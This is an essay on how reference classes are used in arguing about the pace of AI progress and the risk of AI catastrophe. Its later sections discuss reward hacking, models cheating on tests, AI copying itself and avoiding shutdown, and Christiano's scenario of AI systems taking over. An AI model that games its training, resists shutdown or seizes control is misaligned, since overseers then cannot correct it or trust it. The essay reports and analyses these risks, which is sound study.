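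Another commenter replied that this was a difference of degree, because even someone predicting this year's lateness from past years has to decide which years still count. That is true, but the difference is large enough to matter. A forecaster can test a 20-year trend by hiding the last five years and predicting them from the first 15. Five events with the same outcome can't test whether the forecaster can tell when the outcome will differ. Even if drawn at random, they would be compatible with a chance of up to 45 per cent that the sixth turns out differently, and if someone picked them because they agreed, they set no limit on that chance.

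## Judging comparisons in arguments about AI progress

People who argue about the pace of AI rely mostly on four comparisons: failed AI forecasts, general-purpose technologies such as electricity, past accelerations in economic growth, and investment booms that ended in a crash. A reader can ask the same questions about each comparison: who makes it, what rule selects the cases, how many there are, which are missing, and what conclusion the included cases can support.

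### AI's failed forecasts

Sceptics expect another disappointment because AI researchers have promised too much before. Their first example is usually the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which suggested that ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could reason and converse within a decade. It ended with prototypes that found few buyers.

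Lists of AI forecasts that are famous for being wrong select on the outcome, so they leave out successes. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports that most attempts to forecast AI have done poorly, but it also describes a success. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. The paper suggests that most other forecasts did worse because they concerned vague goals, such as "machine intelligence", that nobody could measure.

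Even the famous failed forecasts are hard to score. The Dartmouth proposal predicted an advance on one or more problems, and Newell and Simon brought to the workshop a program that could prove theorems in logic, so a generous rater could count that forecast as met.

Forecasts that human-level AI would exist by now have all failed, but this is weaker evidence against later forecasts than it seems. Until something happens for the first time, every forecast that it would happen by an earlier date is wrong. For example, the day before the Wright brothers' first powered flight, every forecast that powered flight would be achieved by then had also failed.

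The failures are better evidence about schedules. Dartmouth and the Fifth Generation were projects with staff and a deadline, so they belong in a class with ambitious research projects from other fields, such as nuclear fusion. In 1958 the British physicist Sir John Cockcroft predicted commercial fusion power in two decades, and within months he had to withdraw the result that had prompted it. A record like this is a reason to doubt an AI company's deadline, but it gives no special reason to doubt AI.

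Recent forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. In the 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers' median forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys a year apart. A forecaster who had moved these dates later to correct for the optimism of the 1960s would probably have made them less accurate.

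### Electricity and slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) use a different reference class. They expect AI to resemble earlier general-purpose technologies, including electricity and the internet, so a "normal" technology can still have large effects. They use "normal technology" to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it.

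*AI as Normal Technology* separates three processes that move at different speeds. Researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organisations adopt the products and adapt to them. In Narayanan's slides on the paper, language models are an example of a method, an AI code editor is an example of a product, and individuals using the editor to create simple apps is an example of early adoption.

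AI methods can improve quickly. Benchmark scores mainly measure these methods, so they are a poor guide to whether a product is useful. Products take longer to develop where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine, because developers have to show that the products are safe. Adoption can go only as fast as people and institutions change. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the largest economic effects will take decades, even if AI's abilities keep growing. They also expect much human work to shift towards directing and checking AI systems. They favor policies that make society more resilient over drastic measures to prevent superintelligence.

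IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies* describes how electric dynamos had no visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

The selection rule is reasonable, since economists had established the category before anyone applied it to chatbots. But the category contains few cases, and they spread at different speeds. The internet spread much faster than electricity, partly because telephone lines and computers were already in place, and AI companies can now reach customers through the internet. The category also provides no evidence about technologies that help with their own adoption, for example by rewriting the old software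 that an office would otherwise spend years replacing.

*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*. In it, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that people were already adopting AI quickly in fields where Narayanan and Kapoor expected caution to slow it down. Alexander also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until they produce superintelligence. The scenario needs very little diffusion at first because its crucial step takes place inside an AI company, which can use a new model for research on the day it finishes training.

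In their joint *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the two sides later agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone builds a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. So they mainly disagree about whether it will arrive soon, which the history of electricity cannot settle.

Figures for 2026 show the gap between AI use and its economic effect. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September, up from more than 800 million a year earlier. Yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that US output per hour in nonfarm businesses was only 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year before, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. Software shows a similar gap on a smaller scale. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang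 in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account well, but they are weak evidence against *AI 2027*, because both sides expected modest economy-wide effects at this stage. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly objects to concluding from gradual effects that AI belongs with past technologies. The effects may be gradual only at first. Better evidence would come from inside AI companies, where the two views differ most.

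### Growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson uses a reference class that implies much faster change. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found three periods of roughly exponential growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under foraging, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. If another transition multiplied the growth rate by as much as either of the earlier two did, output would double every 9 to 16 days.

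Hanson states his rule clearly, but it yields only three modes and two transitions, and the figures for early periods are reconstructions. The forecast also depends heavily on the current doubling time of world output, which it takes to be 6.3 years. Output has recently grown by about 3 per cent a year, so it doubles in about 23 years. Using 23 years in the same calculation gives a new doubling time of between five weeks and seven months.

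Hanson's history of growth modes omits accelerations that faded without starting a new mode, such as China's strong economic expansion under the Song dynasty a thousand years ago. To estimate how often a promising technology starts a new mode, a forecaster would need to count these episodes along with the two successes. Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. His history shows that growth can become a hundred times faster, but two transitions cannot give a useful probability that AI will cause a third.

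Ordinary growth today is weak evidence against a forecast of explosive growth. If a new kind of activity began at a thousandth of the economy and doubled every month, nobody would notice it in the early statistics, but after ten months it would be about as large as everything else combined.

### Investment booms

Some investors expect AI to follow Britain's railway mania of the 1840s or the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. In both cases, companies built far more than customers would pay for at the time, and share prices collapsed. But people remember these booms because they collapsed, so the two cases are weak evidence of how often heavy investment in a new technology ends that way.

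Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, who study business history, supplied the missing cases in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019). They collected 88 technologies from about 150 years, including some that never had a bubble. They found that bubbles were more likely when:

- nobody knew how the technology would make money
- investors could buy shares in companies devoted to it
- many of the investors were inexperienced
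- the technology lent itself to an exciting story

AI meets at least some of these conditions. For instance, Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave the public a direct way to bet on a company devoted to AI. The conditions are useful warning signs, but coders would ideally score each technology from newspapers printed before its shares peaked, to avoid hindsight.

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of capital investment for the year, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Not all of this is for AI. The size of a boom doesn't show that it will end in a crash, since the railways and a successful investment programme would both look expensive halfway through.

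A technology can remain useful after investment in it crashes. Trains kept running on the lines built during the railway mania, and cheap fibre-optic cable from the telecoms boom later carried internet traffic. AI progress could still slow after a crash, because companies would have less money for computing power. The comparison with past booms is therefore relevant to the pace of AI progress only through funding, and a forecaster should estimate that effect separately.

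| Comparison | Usual selection rule | Cases missing from the usual list | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed AI forecasts | Famous and wrong | Forecasts that were right or too cautious | Doubt about ambitious deadlines |
| General-purpose technologies | Wide economic effects | Technologies that help with their own adoption | Delay before the whole economy changes |
| Growth modes | Long periods of steady exponential growth | Accelerations that faded | Much faster growth is possible |
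| Investment booms | Famous crashes | Heavy investment without a crash | Warning signs for investors |

### Extending AI's own trends

A forecaster can avoid these comparisons by extending the trend in AI's past results, and others can test this method on held-out data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI ability. The researchers fitted each curve to the early results, checked its predictions against later ones, then added another result and repeated the test.

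Three of the four measures showed a clear acceleration when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Scores for these models rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. A single straight line best fit the scores on the fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. This may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, or because its data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared. The three measures that accelerated mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

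One of the four measures is METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR originally found the horizon doubling every 7 months, while models released from 2024 onwards showed a doubling roughly every 3.5 months. In two years, a three-hour horizon would grow to about 32 hours at the slower rate, which is most of a working week, and to about 350 hours at the faster one, which is about two months of full-time work.

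The choice of start date matters more here than many details of the analysis. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the calculation treats uncertain human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent each time. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

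Equal steps on a chart of AI time horizons may not be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Rapid growth through the easier range would therefore exaggerate how quickly AI was learning to handle harder work.

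### How much faster did AI improve in 2026?

In November 2026 OpenAI published a longer record of a more basic measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before later training turns it into an assistant. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should track this measure. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* how researchers calculate it. They take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token (a word or part of a word) and average the results, so a lower loss means better predictions.

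According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the correct token.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results for 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR estimates the speedup at roughly 4 to 10 times, depending on how the researchers fit the trend.

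The earlier rate averages two very different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. ChatGPT introduced the public to GPT-3.5 in November 2022, and GPT-4 followed four months later, so by those dates loss was falling at 0.24 a year, faster than in 2026. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was then little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. An analyst who starts with GPT-4 will therefore find almost no progress before 2026 and an acceleration far greater than sevenfold.

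A simple explanation, from the LessWrong user gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released a model in about March 2026 that combined two years of research. On this view, 2026 was partly a year of catching up, and the average rate of progress since GPT-4 is a better guide to the future. If the model with a loss of 0.76 dates from autumn 2026, that rate is about 0.04 a year.

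The two rates lead to very different plans. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once loss reaches about 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to that level would take less than five months at the 2026 rate, but about a year and a half at the longer-run average. There are too few results since February to tell which rate will continue. Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is a measurement error, but doubts it himself. OpenAI acknowledges that its test data are limited.

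The acceleration can disappear under a different measure. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index of AI abilities nor METR's own index shows a matching break in 2026. One reason may be that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for ability.

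In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit on AI development. He also published Anthropic's loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR thinks this curve also steepened in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that ability scores in models whose weights anyone can download rose about half as fast at fixed loss as they did overall. The 95 per cent interval for this ratio ran from 35 to 75 per cent. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a forecaster who looks only at loss will miss about half of their progress.

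METR estimated that Anthropic's progress, measured on Anthropic's own index, had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought that AI had probably caused much of the speedup but had no decisive evidence. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous thread begun in 2024, proposes another cause. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may have made the same change later, in which case AI-assisted research need not be the main explanation.

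Outsiders can't easily settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws the public graph and finds that it also fits a one-off jump for Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

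### Signs of slower change

AI appears less capable in companies' records of actual work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extended METR's measure to September 2026 and got a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success. The horizons he derived from internal data were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so the METR figure was 133 and 177 times as long, respectively. He calculated that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstated both internal horizons by more than a hundredfold.

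Naam's comparison is strong evidence against treating a benchmark horizon as the length of job that AI can do reliably at work. But the 80 per cent threshold makes the gap especially large. OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so a 50 per cent horizon would be far longer than 12 minutes. Some of the tasks may be impossible as written, and if a quarter were, even a perfect agent could not reach 80 per cent. The 46 per cent was also double the figure for March, so the same records show both unreliable agents and rapid improvement.

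Google DeepMind's report of October 2026 is more direct evidence of slower change. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that the company found no significant acceleration in its AI progress. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company credited an unusually strong new model to more computing power and organisational investment. The following month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The report deserves more weight for the period it covers because it gave measurements, while he gave a general judgement, but the situation may have changed since.

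These results weaken two optimistic arguments: that success on long benchmark tasks means AI can reliably do equally long jobs, and that research must speed up in proportion to the amount of code AI writes. METR's *Notes* similarly report that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

Two sceptical arguments have also turned out to be weak. Past failures of AI forecasting were a poor guide to progress in 2025 and 2026, which included proofs of famous mathematical conjectures. Anyone who took the flat stretch in OpenAI's loss for a permanent plateau was proved wrong within months. METR's finding that AI tools slowed down experienced programmers in early 2025, a favourite example among sceptics, also needs updating. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data suggesting that more recent models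 speed programmers up, though with a caveat about the method.

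## Judging comparisons in arguments about AI catastrophe

Forecasters usually learn within a few years whether they were right about the pace of AI progress. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction this way, so people on both sides rely on comparisons with failed predictions of doom, with technologies that humanity has survived, or with species that died out after humans arrived. These comparisons lead to very different conclusions, and people who spend weeks discussing them may still disagree.

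### A study of the disagreement

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI far lower than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute followed this up in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk below 1 per cent, and 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put it above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of the concerned group.

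For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, debated on an online forum and held video calls in pairs, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people or a world economy below $1 trillion a year.

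| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| A very bad outcome from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| A very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

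"Very bad outcomes" here include extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being.

In odds, the concerned group's estimate of existential catastrophe was about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and 210 times at the end. The debate probably narrowed the gap by even less than this, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited the growing response to AI risk from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4.

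Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since in a final survey each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Different expectations about the next few years also explain little of it. The researchers and participants listed about 250 possible events before 2030 that might change people's minds. One of the best was a finding by METR or a similar organisation that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning whether this had happened would be expected to close the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5 per cent. This is partly because a person's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, so someone at 0.1 per cent cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of moving to 1 per cent.

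Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of mental work. They disagreed about how soon AI would surpass people at everything else, whether it would develop goals that led it to kill everyone, how hard that would be, and how well society would respond.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the groups started from different reference classes. Sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinctions that often followed the arrival of a more intelligent species. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. But sceptics thought it extraordinary that AI would wipe out a species that had lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it extraordinary that people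 would survive alongside something smarter than themselves.

The study records how people use the competing reference classes when someone is there to object. It cannot show how common these views are, because it had only 22 participants and the researchers chose them for their disagreement.

### Failed predictions of doom

A sceptic with the alias Blake suggested looking at how earlier theories of catastrophe had turned out, such as those about the "population bomb", Halley's Comet, the Y2K computer bug and nuclear war. Blake said that such theories, "grounded more in guesswork than math", had not come true, but accepted that it was too early to judge the one about nuclear war. Blake also thought the warnings had usefully pointed out possible risks.

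Blake's reference class has four cases, one of them unresolved, and Blake seems to have chosen them only because they came to mind. People remember the comet panic because it was groundless. They tend to remember a warning that came true, such as the many warnings of a pandemic before 2020, as part of the history of the disaster rather than as a prediction. The list also mixes false alarms with dangers that people may have averted. Few computers failed on 1 January 2000, but programmers had spent years repairing software to prevent failures. Counting Y2K as a failed prediction assumes that the repairs made no difference.

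A fairer class might contain every warning of a global disaster that a national academy of science published between 1950 and 2000. Coders would sort the warnings into those that came true, those that people acted on, those that proved groundless and those that are still open. They would probably disagree about many of the warnings that people acted on, so they should report the share of groundless warnings as a range.

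When asked for the sceptics' best arguments, Stella, a concerned participant, described a better reference class, made up of arguments that take many steps, lack direct evidence and use vague concepts such as "intelligence". Stella wrote that such arguments "are often wrong". A researcher could test this on subjects unrelated to extinction, where both successes and failures are recorded, but nobody in the study offered a count of them.

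### Why survivors find only failures

A further problem with predictions of extinction is that nobody would be left to record one that came true. Imagine 1,000 worlds, each facing five separate, predicted threats of extinction. If each threat has a 10 per cent chance of ending the world, about 590 worlds will survive all five (0.9⁵ = 0.59). If each has only a 0.1 per cent chance, about 995 will survive. In either case, historians in every surviving world will find five failed predictions, so they cannot tell from that record whether the risks were small or their world was lucky.

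Philosophers disagree about whether the historians may also count their own survival as evidence. If they may, their survival favours the safer case by 0.995/0.59, or about 1.7 to 1, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of that case to 63 per cent. If they must take their survival for granted, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the record leaves the odds unchanged. On either view, five failed predictions are weak evidence that the sixth will fail.

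This observation effect applies only when a disaster leaves nobody to keep records. People would have noticed a technology that killed a tenth of humanity, so the absence of such a disaster is evidence about how likely one is. Forecasters can also sometimes use smaller disasters to estimate the chance of larger ones. Asteroids are the best example, as Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of impacts large enough to cause a global catastrophe. This method depends on a known relationship between the size of impacts and how often they happen, and nobody has established a similar relationship for accidents involving AI.

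### New technologies in general

A wider reference class includes every new technology. Several sceptics in the study thought AI might remain a tool, with effects more like those of the internet. Ume, a concerned participant, said one of the sceptics' best arguments was that people would notice AI's dangers in time to deal with them.

No technology has ended humanity, but the upper limit this puts on the risk depends on which technologies we count. Counting 1,000 inventions gives a limit of 0.3 per cent per invention by the rule of three, but most inventions, such as the bicycle, could never have killed everyone. A class limited to technologies that scientists have seriously discussed as a route to extinction, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, might have three members. The exact limit would then be 63 per cent, which rules out very little. These technologies also still exist,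 so their record is incomplete, and the observation effect applies to all of them.

Some of AI's makers say it could cause human extinction, which is unusual for a technology. In 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that called reducing this risk a global priority. Perhaps the nearest precedent is the Manhattan Project, where physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated from well-tested theory that it would not, and they were right. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate what a future system will do.

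A sceptic can reply that a company advertises its product's power by calling the product dangerous. Such warnings are evidence of danger only to the extent that makers give them more often when the danger is real than when it is not, and there are too few earlier cases to measure this difference. The warnings are a good reason not to put AI in the same reference class as bicycles, but they are not enough to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

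### Less capable species and societies

The concerned group's favourite example was the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Teshi, a member of the group, expected advanced AI to determine the planet's future much as humans, rather than other mammals, now shape most of its surface.

Most of the largest mammal species in Australia and the Americas died out after people arrived, though changes in climate may have contributed, while most of Africa's survived. Among all known mammal species, fewer than 2 per cent have died out since 1500. The base rate for extinction can therefore be well over half or below 2 per cent, depending on which animals, places and dates a forecaster includes. A forecaster who uses the higher rate would have to explain why humans facing AI are more like the large mammals that died out than like mammals in general.

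One concerned participant looked more closely at a reference class of this kind, the other human species that died out after *Homo sapiens* appeared. The record turned out to be "substantially less bleak" than the participant had thought, and they lowered their forecast of catastrophe from 22.9 to 17.5 per cent. This was one of the few times in the study that evidence about a reference class changed someone's forecast.

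Blake replied to the comparison with other species by pointing to cockroaches. People kill them at home, but no society has tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that a superior species will deliberately exterminate an inferior one, but a weaker objection to extinction as a side effect, because people have unintentionally wiped out many species by clearing the land they lived on.

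Comparisons with human societies can be just as selective. The Aztec and Inca empires fell soon after the Spanish arrived, but Japan and Siam kept their independence in the nineteenth century despite pressure from much stronger Western powers. A fair count would start from a general list of first contacts between societies with very different weapons, including contacts that led to trade or a lasting treaty. Researchers would have to judge each side's strength from what was known before the contact, because otherwise they could end up labelling whichever side won as "more capable".

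The result would also depend on which outcome the coders recorded. Many conquered peoples lost their land and government, often with terrible loss of life, but have descendants today. A reference class of conquests could suggest a high chance that the weaker side loses control and a much lower chance that it dies out. Someone who uses it to argue that AI will cause extinction has to explain why AI would go further than most human conquerors did.

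People also disagree about whether human-built machines belong in either class. Blake thought that past extinctions had often come from competition for scarce resources, and that a highly intelligent AI could find abundant energy without competing with people. But Xander expected AI to face the most scarcity in its early years, when Earth's resources would be most useful to it. One sceptic expected AI to absorb human values because it learns from human data. Stella answered that a system could imitate people's behaviour in training without sharing the mental processes behind it, and then behave quite differently in unfamiliar situations.

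These arguments are about why more capable groups displace less capable ones. If the cause is competition between rivals that developed independently, AI may be an exception, since people choose how to train it and can test it before release. If a large enough gap in ability is sufficient, who built the machine matters much less. We cannot tell from history which explanation is right, because no species has ever designed a more capable one. As in other games of reference class tennis, the exchange is useful because it shows which difference each player thinks would change the outcome.

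### The argument that no reference class will do

Narayanan and Kapoor, who later wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, conclude that governments should not base policy on any of these comparisons. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a skeptic.

- *Counting past cases.* They argue that AI extinction has no suitable reference class. Animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents tell us nothing about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that the difference from other forecasts is one of degree, because no event has a single correct class.
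- *Calculating from a theory.* This works for asteroids because they obey well-understood physical laws. There is no such theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.
- *Trusting a forecaster's judgement.* Without cases or a theory, they write, such estimates are guesses. In the 2022 tournament, a high estimate from the experts was at least 100 times a low one from the superforecasters.

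In their view, a good track record would not solve the problem, because skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to forecasting human extinction from AI. Scoring rules also barely penalise people who exaggerate small risks. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a figure below 1 per cent. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts, scored by a common rule, to show reliably that the first is better.

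That number is so high because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores far more than the small difference in skill does. If both answered the same questions, and all the events had true chances below 1 per cent, about a thousand questions would usually be enough. A tournament on rare events could therefore identify people who habitually overstate risks of this size, though one-in-a-million risks would require far more questions. Their other objection, that skill at forecasting ordinary rare events might not carry over to AI, would still apply.

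Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an expert's hunch cannot legitimately justify restricting what people can do, because a government owes those people reasons they can examine. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that do more good than harm even if the risk of catastrophe is negligible. They do not object to forecasts of AI milestones, which people can check.

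They suspect that risk estimates are too high because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the communities that produce them. They say there are also reasons the estimates might be too low but do not examine those reasons, arguing that the burden of proof is on people who want restrictions. That is a defensible political view, but it does not help establish how large the risk is.

### Deciding without a reliable number

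Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for unique or rare events are useful in general and can be useful for policy. Stating a number shows how far apart two people are, since both might call the risk "serious" when one means 1 per cent and the other 30.

A reader of the original essay objected that uncertainty about the risk weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restrictions on AI development were likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is a judgement about a probability they considered impossible to estimate. The reader also asked why policies should have to be helpful if the risk is negligible but not if it is high.

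A simple calculation shows why it is hard to avoid an estimate altogether. Suppose a safety rule would cost $20 billion and cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by a tenth. Suppose also that the catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, roughly a year of world output. The rule is worth its cost if

probability × 0.1 × $100 trillion > $20 billion

which means a probability above 0.2 per cent. A government that trusts these figures and rejects the rule on grounds of cost is acting as though the probability were lower than that, even if it refuses to name a number. Requiring every policy to be worthwhile at negligible risk would have the same effect as using an estimate close to zero, because it would exclude every measure whose only benefit is to prevent a catastrophe.

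Officials can use this calculation without a precise forecast, because they only have to decide whether the risk is above or below 0.2 per cent. They can also check whether the answer changes under different assumptions about the damage or the rule's effect. In the 2023 study, the median sceptic's estimate was 0.12 per cent, below the threshold, and the median concerned participant's was 20 per cent, far above it, so officials would still have to decide which estimate is more credible. For a rule that cost $1 billion, the threshold would be 0.01 per cent, and the rule would be justified on either group's median estimate.

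Another reader pointed out that a single probability mixes the danger with people's response to it. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of extinction might be low because people would try to deflect it, but they would still need to try. Officials should ask for two estimates, one with the proposed measure and one without it.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can reliably tell a 1 per cent risk of AI extinction from a 3 per cent one, and officials should treat published figures as summaries of opinion. This does not mean that the risk is small or that a government can ignore it.

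### Arguments from a mechanism

Some of the most prominent warnings in 2026 depend very little on reference classes. In November Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. But a takeover need not cause extinction, so his figures cannot be compared directly with the 2023 forecasts of existential catastrophe.

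Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He put the three-year chance near 50 per cent if AI companies fail to take proactive steps, according to *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Christiano describes how an AI takeover could happen through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research from humans and each generation helps build a more capable one. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), he discusses reward hacks, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted. He says that fixing these and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds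 of keeping superintelligence under control. Without a slowdown, he sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

If Christiano's two one-year figures rest on the same assumptions, they imply roughly a 30 per cent chance that such a system, once it existed, would take over within the year (0.10/0.33). He compares AI's control with the control humans have today only to explain what he means by a takeover, so finding a species that lived peacefully beside humans would do little to refute him.

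A critic should instead examine the steps in the argument. The evidence for them varies in quality. AI companies can measure how much AI speeds up their research, though their reports from 2026 conflict. They can also count how often models cheat on tests. But there is no record of how often a model that cheats on tests goes on to seize power, so this step needs the most support from theory.

How a forecaster breaks the argument into steps can also decide the answer. Teshi noticed that sceptics usually listed the things that had to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed the things that had to go right for it to survive. If five things must go wrong and each has a 30 per cent chance, the risk is 0.3⁵, or 0.2 per cent. If five things must go right and each has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of survival is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, and the risk is 67 per cent. Each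 guess looks reasonable on its own. Both calculations treat the steps as independent, although a company that is careless about one safeguard is probably careless about others. The sceptics' list also leaves out other routes to disaster, and the concerned participants' list leaves out other ways to survive. To compare the two views, forecasters would need to agree on one set of steps, estimate each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and add the other routes.

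Christiano's reputation is unlikely to settle the matter. The 2023 study asked participants how they would react if at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano, halved their own estimates of the risk by 2030. The median concerned participant would have cut their forecast from 25 to 6 per cent, while the median sceptic would not have changed theirs.

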